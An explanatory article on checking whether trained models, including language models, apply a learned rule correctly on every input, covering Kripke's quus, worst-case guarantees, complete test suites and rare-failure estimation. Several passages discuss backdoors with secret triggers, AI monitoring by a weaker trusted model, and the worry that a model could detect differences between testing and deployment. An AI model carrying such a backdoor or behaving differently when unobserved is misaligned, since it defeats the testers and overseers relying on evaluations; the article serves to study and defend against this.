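# Checking that a model which has learned a rule applies it correctly to every input, including adversarial ones

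## Fitting the examples, being correct and being consistent

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a program, or model, until its outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs with the right labels or sums with the right answers. Developers don't write out the rule that the model should follow, but hope that it will learn the general rule behind the examples and apply it to new inputs. Image classifiers are trained this way, and so are large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word.

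The examples alone do not show whether that hope is justified, because a model can match all of them and still give a wrong answer on an input that nobody tried. An adversary can search for such an input, or can have planted one in advance. Researchers in learning theory, software testing, cryptography and neural networks have developed many ways of checking, from trying a random sample of inputs to proving that no input in a stated set leads to a wrong answer. These checks support different claims about a model, and the claims are easy to confuse. Addition is a convenient example for distinguishing them, because everyone agrees on the right answers.

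### Plus and quus

Suppose a learner has practised addition only on numbers smaller than 57, and has got every sum right. The next problem is 68 + 57. The expected answer is 125, but the philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked what in the learner's past makes 125 the right way to go on. To press the question he invented a rival operation, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
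- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so a learner's answers on those pairs give no evidence for one rule over the other. The rules differ on 68 + 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. The number 57 is arbitrary. Moving the cut-off to a million, or replacing the 5 with a 6, produces another rule that fits the same pairs, and infinitely many rules fit any finite list of sums. Testing more sums eliminates some of these rules but still leaves infinitely many, unless the tester assumes in advance which faulty systems are possible (software testers call that set a fault domain).

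In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument about what people mean by their words to language models, with the training data in place of the learner's past sums. They argue that success on those data, or on any finite set of further tests, does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule. Kripke granted that the quus hypothesis is a wild thing to believe about a person. It is less wild for a trained model, because the models that Barman and colleagues trained to add lost most of their accuracy on numbers a few digits longer than the training ones.

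### Four claims about a model

A little notation helps here. Let f be the model, so that f(x) is its output on the input x. Let s be the specification, a precise statement of which outputs count as correct for each input. In the simplest case there is one correct output, s(x), and for addition it is the sum. X is the set of inputs on which the model has to be right, and E is the finite part of X that served as examples. The inferred rule, r, is the general rule that the learner has drawn from the examples, whether it states the rule or only acts on it. Someone who says that a model "has learned to add" may then be making any of four claims:

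1. The model fits the examples: f(x) = s(x) for every x in E.
2. The model has inferred the right rule: r is the same as s.
3. The model is consistent: it applies r every time, across repeated tries, rewordings and unfamiliar inputs.
4. The model is correct everywhere: X contains no counterexample, that is, no input on which f violates s.

Fitting the examples doesn't guarantee any of the other three properties. The learner who has picked up quus fits every sum of numbers below 57 but has the wrong rule. A model trained only on sums written in digits may answer all of those correctly but be inconsistent when the question is "sixty-eight plus fifty-seven" in words, giving 125 on one try and 115 on the next. A lookup table that holds the 3,249 sums of numbers below 57 and returns a blank for anything else also fits perfectly, but 68 + 57 is a counterexample.

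A learner can have the right rule and still apply it incorrectly to some inputs. For example, a person who understands addition can forget to carry a digit in a long sum. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, such a lapse casts no doubt on the fact that the person means addition by "+", so the failure is one of consistency. Similarly, a learner who carries properly but loses track of the columns after thirty digits has the right rule but will get some forty-digit sum wrong.

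A consistent procedure can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so answers 19 + 19 with 28. Smith applies the same procedure every time, and would have answered all the practice sums correctly if they had been like 12 + 10, where no column needs a carry.

If the rule r that a model has learned is the right rule s, and the model always applies r, then it is correct on every input. But being correct on every input does not show that a model has learned the rule. A table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is correct for every pair in that range, but we would not say that it understands addition.

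Smith's case also shows why the two middle claims are awkward to test. He could be described as meaning addition and making a systematic mistake, or as following a different rule, addition without carrying, and making no mistakes. Both descriptions predict the same answer to every sum. But we can say that 28 is wrong without choosing between them. The claim of correctness everywhere compares only f with s, so a single counterexample refutes it, regardless of what happened inside the learner.

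### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The standard test in machine learning does not address correctness everywhere. Developers set aside part of their data before training, and afterwards measure how often the model errs on this held-out part. The result is an estimate of a probability. Let D be a distribution over X, which assigns to each input the chance that it turns up. The error rate of f is then

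err(f) = the probability, for an input x drawn from D, that f(x) ≠ s(x).

A bound on this error rate is an average-case guarantee, which limits how often a model errs on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Held-out examples keep a developer from mistaking memorization for learning, because the model cannot have memorized answers to questions that were never in its training data. But they come from the same source as the training examples, so the estimate applies to later use only if future inputs also come from that source.

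The quus learner shows how much a model's error rate can depend on that assumption. If D spreads its probability evenly over pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, the learner's error rate is zero, and it will pass every held-out test drawn from D, however long. If the numbers in later use range evenly from 0 to 99, the same learner errs on 6,751 of the 10,000 pairs, or about 68%. Barman and colleagues put the sceptic's question in these terms, asking what justifies the assumption that an unbounded domain of future cases has the same distribution as the sample. Many testers add a second test set from a different distribution. This is worth doing, but in Barman and colleagues' view it only adds more cases to a finite record, and they suspect that some benchmarks described as "out of distribution" are quite close to the training data.

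A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, however the input was chosen, so it doesn't refer to a distribution over inputs. The strongest example is correctness on all of X. Narrower guarantees can also be useful, such as a guarantee that a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a certain photograph by no more than a fixed amount per pixel. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) similarly write in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that testing on a separate data set reveals average-case performance, while safety-critical uses also require acceptable performance in the worst case.

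The two kinds of guarantee coincide only when the error rate is exactly zero. If D gives every input in X some chance of appearing, a zero error rate means that no counterexample exists. However, random tests can only put an upper bound on the error rate, and that bound is always above zero. If X contains a billion equally likely inputs, a bound of one in a million still allows up to a thousand wrong answers.

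### Adversaries, accidents and backdoors

A thousand wrong answers in a billion would be excellent for many purposes, but not when somebody gains from finding them. An adversary studies the model and picks whichever input suits him instead of drawing inputs from D, so a failure with a probability of one in a million under D can happen every time he uses the system. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After an adversary adds calculated noise, too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Random noise from a bad camera would be very unlikely to have this exact pattern.

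A model can fail on rare inputs even when nobody has planted a weakness in it. Kohli and colleagues also describe software agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Randomly generated mazes almost never exposed the problem, but a deliberate search did. The weakness was an accidental result of what training had and had not taught the agents.

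A backdoor is an exception that someone has deliberately built into a model, which behaves normally on almost all other inputs. The input, or feature of an input, that activates the backdoor is called the trigger. Quus would be a poor backdoor in an adding machine because its exception covers every sum that includes a number of 57 or more. A careful saboteur would make the machine add correctly except on one pair of four-digit numbers that only he knows. There are 81 million such pairs, so a test of 10,000 random ones has about one chance in 8,100 of including the trigger.

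Smith's error, by contrast, was accidental and easy to find. The last column needs a carry for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, so ten random two-digit sums would miss the error only about one time in 400. Accidental errors are not always so easy to find, as the mazes show, but they have a cause in the training or the design, and a tester who can guess the cause knows where to look. A saboteur can choose a trigger that no such guess would lead to, and he already knows where the failure is because he put it there. The outputs may be identical whether an error is accidental or deliberate, and a wrong answer on one pair of numbers violates the specification equally in either case.

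How well a tester or attacker can search depends on what they can see of the model. With black-box access they see only its inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows them its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) and its internal computation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies attackers similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to CADE's summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, white-box attackers have full knowledge of the system and black-box attackers have only limited access.

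### Replies to Kripke's sceptic

Kripke presents his argument through a sceptic who concedes even more than white-box access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she grants that the learner remembers everything, calculates faultlessly and has all the facts about his own mind and behaviour in view. She accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but denies that any of those facts makes it true that he meant plus, and not quus, all along. Even if he had an explicit instruction in mind, such as to put two heaps of marbles together and count the result, he may have meant "quount" by "count", an operation that matches counting only for small heaps. Each instruction that is supposed to fix the meaning of another needs a further instruction to fix its own.

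The reply that philosophers have discussed most appeals to dispositions. It says that to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum, even in cases that never come up, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Kripke's sceptic has three answers. First, a person's dispositions are finite too, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers too large for that person ever to add. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes, so on this view Smith would have to count as correctly following some odd rule of his own. Third, what someone is disposed to answer doesn't determine what the rule requires him to answer. The philosopher Simon Blackburn responded to the first point that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be there without any change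 in its nature, while a person who added numbers of unlimited size would need an impossibly large brain.

Barman and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. Training fixes the probability of each next word across types of context, which looks like a disposition that covers new cases, but one can still ask whether it is a disposition to compute plus or quus. The sceptic's argument seems weaker here than it is for people, at least on a limited set of inputs. If the weights are fixed and the program involves no chance, then f(x) is already settled for every input it can accept, tested or not. Whether f agrees with plus on that set is therefore settled too, though it is difficult to find out. Her point about error still holds, because inspecting the weights cannot establish that f *ought* to have returned 125, which has to come from s.

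Another reply is that learners have inductive biases, which are preferences for some rules over others that fit the same examples. A bias towards simplicity would favour plus, which needs no special clause for numbers above 56. Kripke considers this appeal to simplicity and rejects it. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout on Kripke's book, explains that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact we cannot observe directly, as with electrons, but the sceptic's complaint is that there is no fact here to have hypotheses about. Barman and colleagues object on different grounds. They ask where the bias enters, and note that a transformer (the design behind current language models) can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but that this does not show it can learn new rules from examples.

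Inductive bias answers a practical worry better than either objection suggests. A learner that prefers simple rules is more likely to learn plus, and experiments can investigate this. However, the bias only makes the right rule probable and does not prevent lapses in applying it. It also gives little assurance against a backdoor, because someone wanted the exception there, no matter how much simpler the model would be without it.

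Kripke's own solution gives up the search for a fact inside the learner and looks to shared practice. A community will say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and if his mistakes are not often bizarre. Barman and colleagues see a difference when they apply this to models. Other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. Agreement "in enough cases" is also a lenient standard, since the saboteur's adding machine would easily meet it despite its single bad pair among 81 million.

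Shared practice does supply the specification. People who disagree about what makes it true that anyone means addition by "+" still agree that 68 + 57 is 125, and they can write that standard down before looking at any model.

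## Writing the specification and working out what passed tests prove

People agree on the answer to a sum, but not on what makes a summary good or advice safe. Before testing a model on summarizing or giving advice, the tester has to define which outputs count as correct. Passing the tests then shows only that the model met that definition.

### Forms of specification

The strictest form of specification is an exact reference function, which gives one correct output s(x) for each input x. It may be a mathematical definition, or an older and slower program that engineers trust. The tester gives the same input to the model and the reference, and compares their outputs.

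Many tasks have several good answers, so their specifications have to permit a set of outputs. *n-Complete test suites for IOCO* (van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman, 2018) covers this case for systems that exchange inputs and outputs with a user. A system conforms if it only produces outputs that the specification permits at that point in the exchange, so two systems can behave differently and both be correct.

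A specification can also state a property without giving any answers. Addition is symmetric, so f(x, y) should equal f(y, x), and a tester can check this without knowing any sums. But quus is symmetric too, because 68 quus 57 and 57 quus 68 are both 5. A proof of symmetry for every pair of numbers would therefore be a worst-case guarantee, but the learner could still get 68 + 57 wrong.

Symmetry is a simple relation between outputs on related inputs, and other relations reveal more. Adding 1 to one of the numbers should add 1 to the answer, so f(x, y + 1) should equal f(x, y) + 1. Quus fails this test because 68 quus 57 is 5, so 68 quus 58 should be 6, but it is also 5. Together with f(x, 0) = x, this relation determines every sum of whole numbers, so the pair is as strong as a reference function. Checking the relation only on a sample is much weaker. The saboteur's adding machine, which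 errs on one pair of four-digit numbers, breaks the relation in only two places among some 81 million.

Relations are most useful when nobody can compute the right answer. A bank may not know what credit score an applicant deserves, but it can require that a higher income never lowers the score if nothing else changes. Meeting this requirement doesn't show that the scores are right, because a model that gives everyone the same score would also meet it.

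The least demanding form of specification is a standard of acceptability, which only separates outputs that must never occur from all others. A program can sometimes apply such a standard even when it is hard to define. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest turning "the model writes buggy code" into a precise event by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in "YES". This event is well defined, but it is not quite the one the tester cares about, because GPT-4 can overlook a bug.

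### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that some systems need a worst-case guarantee. A powerful system that failed catastrophically could quickly do irreversible damage, so to be safe it would have to avoid failing too badly on unfamiliar or very rare inputs, as well as perform well on average on the training distribution.

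Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something new and performs poorly, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure, and hoped instead to rule out the malign ones. He suggested formal proof as one way to do this, but a proof needs a specification, and he conceded that the lack of one looked at first like an unfixable problem.

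A reply to Christiano's essay pressed this point, saying that a major difficulty in AI safety is that we can't write down a good specification of what we want. Christiano had suggested using a slow but trusted model as the specification for a faster one. The reply said this might work in theory but would probably take a great deal of computation, since a worst-case guarantee could require orders of magnitude more queries to the trusted model than training does. The two sides moved closer on this, agreeing that checking might be practical if the property is easy for a model to satisfy. This leaves open where the first trusted specification comes from.

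Christiano's answer is to specify less, so that the worst-case guarantee covers only acceptable behaviour and ordinary average-case tests can check quality. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops his proposal, gives his two conditions for a standard of acceptability. First, we should be content with any model that always behaves acceptably and also scores well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour every time should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable.

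For some tasks, a short specification is easy to check even when the right answer is disputed. For example, the right dose from a drug pump depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and doctors may disagree about it, but "never more than 10 millilitres an hour" is a specification that anyone can check. However, 9 millilitres an hour meets that specification and might kill a child. A tighter limit has to account for the patient's weight, then kidney function, and it gradually turns into the full dosing rule.

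Doing nothing isn't always acceptable either, because stopping the pump could also kill the patient. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same problem with blocking an AI system's outputs in an emergency, when there may be no safe action to fall back on. A reply to the essay *learning with catastrophes* points out that assuming some policy avoids catastrophe no matter what nature does is a somewhat strong assumption.

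The Center's example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a plan leading to large-scale harm. That standard is short, but somebody has to judge whether each plan meets it. The Center would give the job to a weaker AI model that people trust. This model would have extra time, could question the assistant and run experiments, and would flag whatever it didn't understand. The Center says it does not yet know how to build a good enough detector. The assistant might find harmful plans that the weaker model could not recognize, and false alarms from harmless plans might be more frequent than real alarms from a dangerous assistant.

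Acceptability is easier to specify than good performance when unacceptable outputs have a simple identifying feature, such as a dose above a limit. When acceptability depends on an output's consequences, the standard may be easy to state but as hard to apply as the original task is to perform. Even a perfect guarantee of acceptability would not show that a model applies its rule correctly to every input, because an acceptable output can still contain an ordinary mistake.

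### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose that the specification is settled, and that a model passes n tests on inputs drawn independently from a distribution D. If its error rate is p, it passes each test with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

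(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A model with a higher error rate than this would have failed at least one of the tests more than 95% of the time.

After 10,000 passes, the bound is 0.03%. If the inputs are 64-bit numbers, all equally likely, that still allows up to about 5.5 quadrillion wrong answers among the 2^64 (about 18 quintillion) possible inputs. Halving the bound takes twice as many tests. Lowering it to a single wrong input would take about three times as many random tests as there are inputs, so it would be quicker to try each input once. Even trying each input once would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

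The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of an error rate below 0.03%, which would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* does start from such a belief, treating every possible error rate as equally likely before testing. After n passes, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is then

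m / (n + m + 1).

With 10,000 passes, this gives about a 1% chance of a failure in the next 100 uses, 50% in the next 10,000 and 99% in the next million. The starting belief is pessimistic for a model that has trained well, but comparing n with m is useful because it shows that a clean record provides little assurance about a period of use much longer than the testing. Both calculations also assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* warns that this is especially hard to ensure if the model itself checks for differences between the two.

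The bound allows for any number of inputs that the model gets wrong, up to its limit. If the model gets exactly one of N equally likely inputs wrong, q different random tests find that input with probability q/N. If tests can repeat inputs, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^q, which is almost the same when q is much smaller than N. For 10,000 tests on 64-bit inputs, the probability is about one in 1.8 quadrillion. A tester who initially gave such an error a 50% chance of existing should still give it almost exactly 50% after 10,000 passes.

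### Complete test suites and combination locks

Testers can choose inputs that target likely mistakes instead of choosing them at random. A school exam can use only a few dozen questions because its author knows what kinds of mistakes people make. Software testers make such assumptions explicit by choosing a fault domain, the set of faulty systems they want to rule out. They call a test suite complete for a fault domain if every system in the domain that violates the specification fails at least one test.

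Without a fault domain, no finite suite is complete for a system that responds to a sequence of inputs. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty system may behave correctly for the first N and then go wrong. A turnstile could work for a thousand coins and pushes and then jam, and no test of a thousand steps or fewer would reveal it. This argument doesn't apply to a program with no memory and a finite set of inputs, because someone could in principle try them all. It does apply to a chatbot with no limit on conversation length, because its reply can depend on everything that came before.

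Much of the theory concerns finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, and its current state determines how it responds to the next input and which state it moves to. A simple turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push on the bar then lets the user through. The traditional fault domain contains every machine with at most m states.

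Edward Moore, one of the founders of this theory, used combination locks to show how many tests that fault domain can require. Suppose the specification describes a box that has ten buttons and never opens, which takes only one state to model. A faulty box that opens when someone enters a secret six-digit code needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six. Since any of the million codes could be the secret one, a suite that is complete for machines with up to seven states has to try them all. Each further digit adds one state and multiplies the number of codes by ten.

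In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a general way to build complete suites, now known as the W-method. Suppose the specification has n states and the faulty system may have up to k more. The tester finds a set P of input sequences that reach every state of the specification, and a set W of sequences that distinguish those states from one another. Each test consists of a sequence from P, then any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, then a sequence from W, and the suite contains every such combination.

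For the turnstile, P contains the empty sequence and a single coin. W needs only a push, because a locked bar holds and an unlocked one gives way. If the tester allows no extra states, the middle part is nothing, a coin or a push, and the method produces five different tests:

- push
- coin, push
- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

As van den Bos and colleagues explain, the tests with no middle part show that the system has at least as many different states as the specification. The tests with one extra input check that every coin or push leads to the right state. A machine with only two states that passes all these tests therefore has no faults.

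The middle part makes the test set large. With 13 possible inputs, each extra state multiplies the number of middle sequences by about 13. A specification with 55 states and an allowance of ten extra ones would require more than 100 trillion input sequences, before adding those that distinguish the states. Ten is a small allowance, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs usually has no sensible way to set an upper limit on that number. In 1964 another pioneer, Frederick Hennie, had asked for practical tests that would still work when the number of states might grow appreciably.

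Vaandrager and Melse answer Hennie by limiting the distance to the extra states instead of their number. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from a chosen set A, such as P above, followed by at most k further inputs. They assume that a bug may add many states, but that these will be close to the ones the designer intended. They prove that suites from the W-method and several related methods are also complete for this domain, without extra tests.

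Their example is a model of the program that handles internet connections (TCP) in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the older result covered faulty machines with up to 57 states, and the new one covers some with up to 9,309. The arithmetic is as follows:

1. The sequences in A reach at most 55 states.
2. Those states have 55 × 13 = 715 outgoing transitions. Reaching the states from the start uses 54 of them, which leaves 661 that can lead to new states.
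3. Each of the 661 new states has 13 transitions of its own, which can lead to another 8,593.
4. The total is 55 + 661 + 8,593 = 9,309.

Moore's lock has only seven states, but the assumption excludes it from the domain when k = 2 because its open state is six inputs from the start. A suite can therefore miss a fault in a seven-state machine even though it would expose any fault in some machines with thousands of states.

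Not every complete suite has the stronger guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse describe a suite of five tests for the turnstile that is complete for machines with up to three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, although each of its states is within one input of a state that A reaches. It responds wrongly to the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

They leave open how often real faults fall within their domain for small k, but they cite an encouraging experiment by Hübner and colleagues, who systematically inserted bugs into an airbag controller and a speed monitor. Test suites from the W-method and a closely related method were significantly better than random tests at finding the bugs, even ones outside the assumed fault domain. This is evidence about the kind of faults programmers make, whereas a saboteur who knows which k the testers use can choose a longer code.

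### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester who has found no failures may still want to know how likely one is. A billion tests would probably all pass whether the error rate is one in 10^10 or one in 10^20, so counting failures can't distinguish the two. Wu and Hilton named this problem low probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution over inputs and a property of outputs that a program can check, the tester has to estimate the probability that an output has the property when that probability is too small to measure by sampling.

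Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the new one, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x). For example, if every failing input is 100,000 times as likely under q as under p, and 100 of 1,000 samples from q fail, the estimated failure rate is 100/1,000 divided by 100,000, or one in a million. The method is unbiased if q gives some chance to every failing input, but the estimate is still zero if the tester finds no failures.

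Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need an example of a failure. It records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. Their main version splits each of n records into two components and combines every first component with every second one, giving n² artificial records. This is valid only if the two components are independent.

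They tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. The rare event was that a particular word or word fragment became the model's top prediction, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random samples, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling.

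Importance sampling wouldn't always be the better method. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate, one in 2^256.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and found that the ranking of the methods depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a tester would not normally know. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events. The main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially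 for these events.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one sample in ten gets past the first threshold, one in ten of those gets past the second, and so on for six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Their method was more accurate than the older ones in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer overestimates. The new method also relies on a fitted distribution of internal numbers, and where the fit was poor, particularly on strings of hexadecimal characters, it badly underestimated the probability of some events.

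The uncertainty in these experiments comes from the input. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods from statistical physics to study such rare events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that earlier importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000.

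Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the number of samples needed by pausing the model partway through its answers. Their program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, continues more copies of the likelier ones and drops some of the rest. It adjusts each answer's weight so that the estimate stays unbiased however well the grouping works. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, their best versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, because an unfinished story often shows no sign yet of whether it will become toxic.

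With this method, testers can reuse their old samples if the specification is revised after the tests. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories more than six times as common, and estimated the new probability from the old samples. Most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new probability. Two methods that had concentrated their samples on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely sampled the stories that the new definition added.

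Estimating the risk from one prompt does not show what will happen when millions of people write their own. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each of a few hundred test prompts is to produce a harmful output, and use this to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce one. Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

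The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. It converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and the theory suggests that the highest score in a set of n prompts rises roughly linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low about a third of the time.

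These forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, but an adversary who adapts to the model will violate this assumption. They also assume that the ten worst test prompts follow the same trend as the worst later prompt. A backdoor need not follow that trend, because a prompt with the trigger might produce the harmful output every time while every other prompt almost never does, and the line would not predict this.

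The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of such failures from the structure of the model, without first observing one. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each were active on one input in 100, the estimate would be one in 10^40. This again assumes that the features activate independently. In the Center's example, a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the results agree. They always do, but an estimator that models one layer at a time and treats the results as independent would put the chance of agreement at 50%.

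No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every model, because the general problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems (known as NP) for which nobody has found a fast solution. The Center aims only for estimates good enough to detect a system that sometimes deliberately acts catastrophically. In its most instructive example, a function is equally likely to have no exceptions or exactly one among N inputs, and it is computationally hard to tell which. The Center considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of the failure probability, which for 64-bit inputs is about 2.7 in 10^20. This estimate is correct on average over many such functions, but the true probability for any one function is either zero or twice the estimate.

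## Comparing the rule a model states with the rule it applies

A model's failure rate does not explain why it fails. A wrong answer may come from a wrong rule or from misapplying the right one, and a right answer may come from a rule that will fail on later inputs. A tester can look for the explanation by asking a language model to state its rule and then checking the statement against its answers.

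### The procedure

The comparison has four steps:

1. Show the model some examples and ask for the general rule, in words or, better, as a program.
2. Run the rule mechanically on new inputs, without the model's help. A computer can run a program, but for a rule in words somebody has to follow it by hand or translate it into code.
3. Ask the model for its own answers to the same inputs, and compare them with the outputs of the stated rule and with the specification.
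4. Repeat the comparison with reruns of the same question, with variants that should not change the answer, and with larger inputs.

For the sum 68 + 57, where the specification gives 125, the tester might see any of these results:

| Stated rule gives | Model answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | No mismatch on this input |
| 125 | 115 | The model stated a correct rule but did not apply it correctly |
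| 115 | 115 | The model applied a wrong rule consistently, like Smith, who never carries |
| 115 | 125 | The model found the answer in some way other than the rule it stated |
| 115 | 5 | The stated rule is wrong, and does not explain the answer either |

The rule a model states is itself an output of the model, and it may be a plausible account that has little to do with how the model found its answers. If the rule matches the model's answers on a few inputs, that is only weak evidence that the model used it. If the stated rule is a program, a tester may be able to prove it correct for every input, but the proof would not cover answers the model gives without running the program.

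### Proposing rules and applying them

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) first showed, in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, that language models can propose rules they cannot apply. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to work out rules from a handful of examples. In one set of tasks, called MiniSCAN, GPT-4 saw 14 commands in made-up words with their translations, and had to write a grammar that would translate new commands. In each of up to three rounds, it proposed up to five grammars, and a program tried them on the examples and returned the best one with a list of its mistakes.

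When a parser applied the final grammars, it translated every new command correctly in more than 80% of the tasks. When GPT-4 applied its own grammars, that figure fell almost to zero. Its accuracy also fell, though less sharply, on the other three kinds of task that Qiu and colleagues tried. They did not expect a language model to match a parser, since earlier work had suggested that such models can struggle with symbolic tasks, but they thought a gap this large was hard to reconcile with GPT-4 understanding the rules it had proposed.

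Scoring only individual answers would have made the gap easy to miss. When GPT-4 translated the commands without stating a grammar, it got 62% of them right but made at least one mistake in every task. On another set of tasks, editing lists of numbers, its accuracy fell more on longer lists when it answered directly than when a program ran the rule it had proposed.

GPT-4 also tended to repair a failed rule by adding an exception. In one case, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from a list. After seeing a mistake, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise remove 2. Like quus, a patched rule can fit all the examples and still be wrong about the next input.

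### Intended and unintended rules on ConceptARC

A model that gives the right answers may have learned a different rule from the one the test's designers intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid.

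The researchers tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images, and returned a rule in words and the finished grid. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished answers from human participants in an earlier study. They graded each rule as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

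In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples only by coincidence, because the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong answer on the new grid.

When given the puzzles as text, with medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 solved 75.6% of them, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. However, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers. The share was also about 27% for Gemini and about 19% for Claude.

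The human figure is uncertain because the earlier study collected no rules from people who answered wrongly, and about 19% of the rules behind correct answers were missing or too unclear to grade. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and leaving out the ungraded rules gives about 9%. People also saw the puzzles as images, so they could not have used shortcuts that depend on the numbers that represent colours in the text version. Nobody has tested whether people would use such shortcuts if they were given the text.

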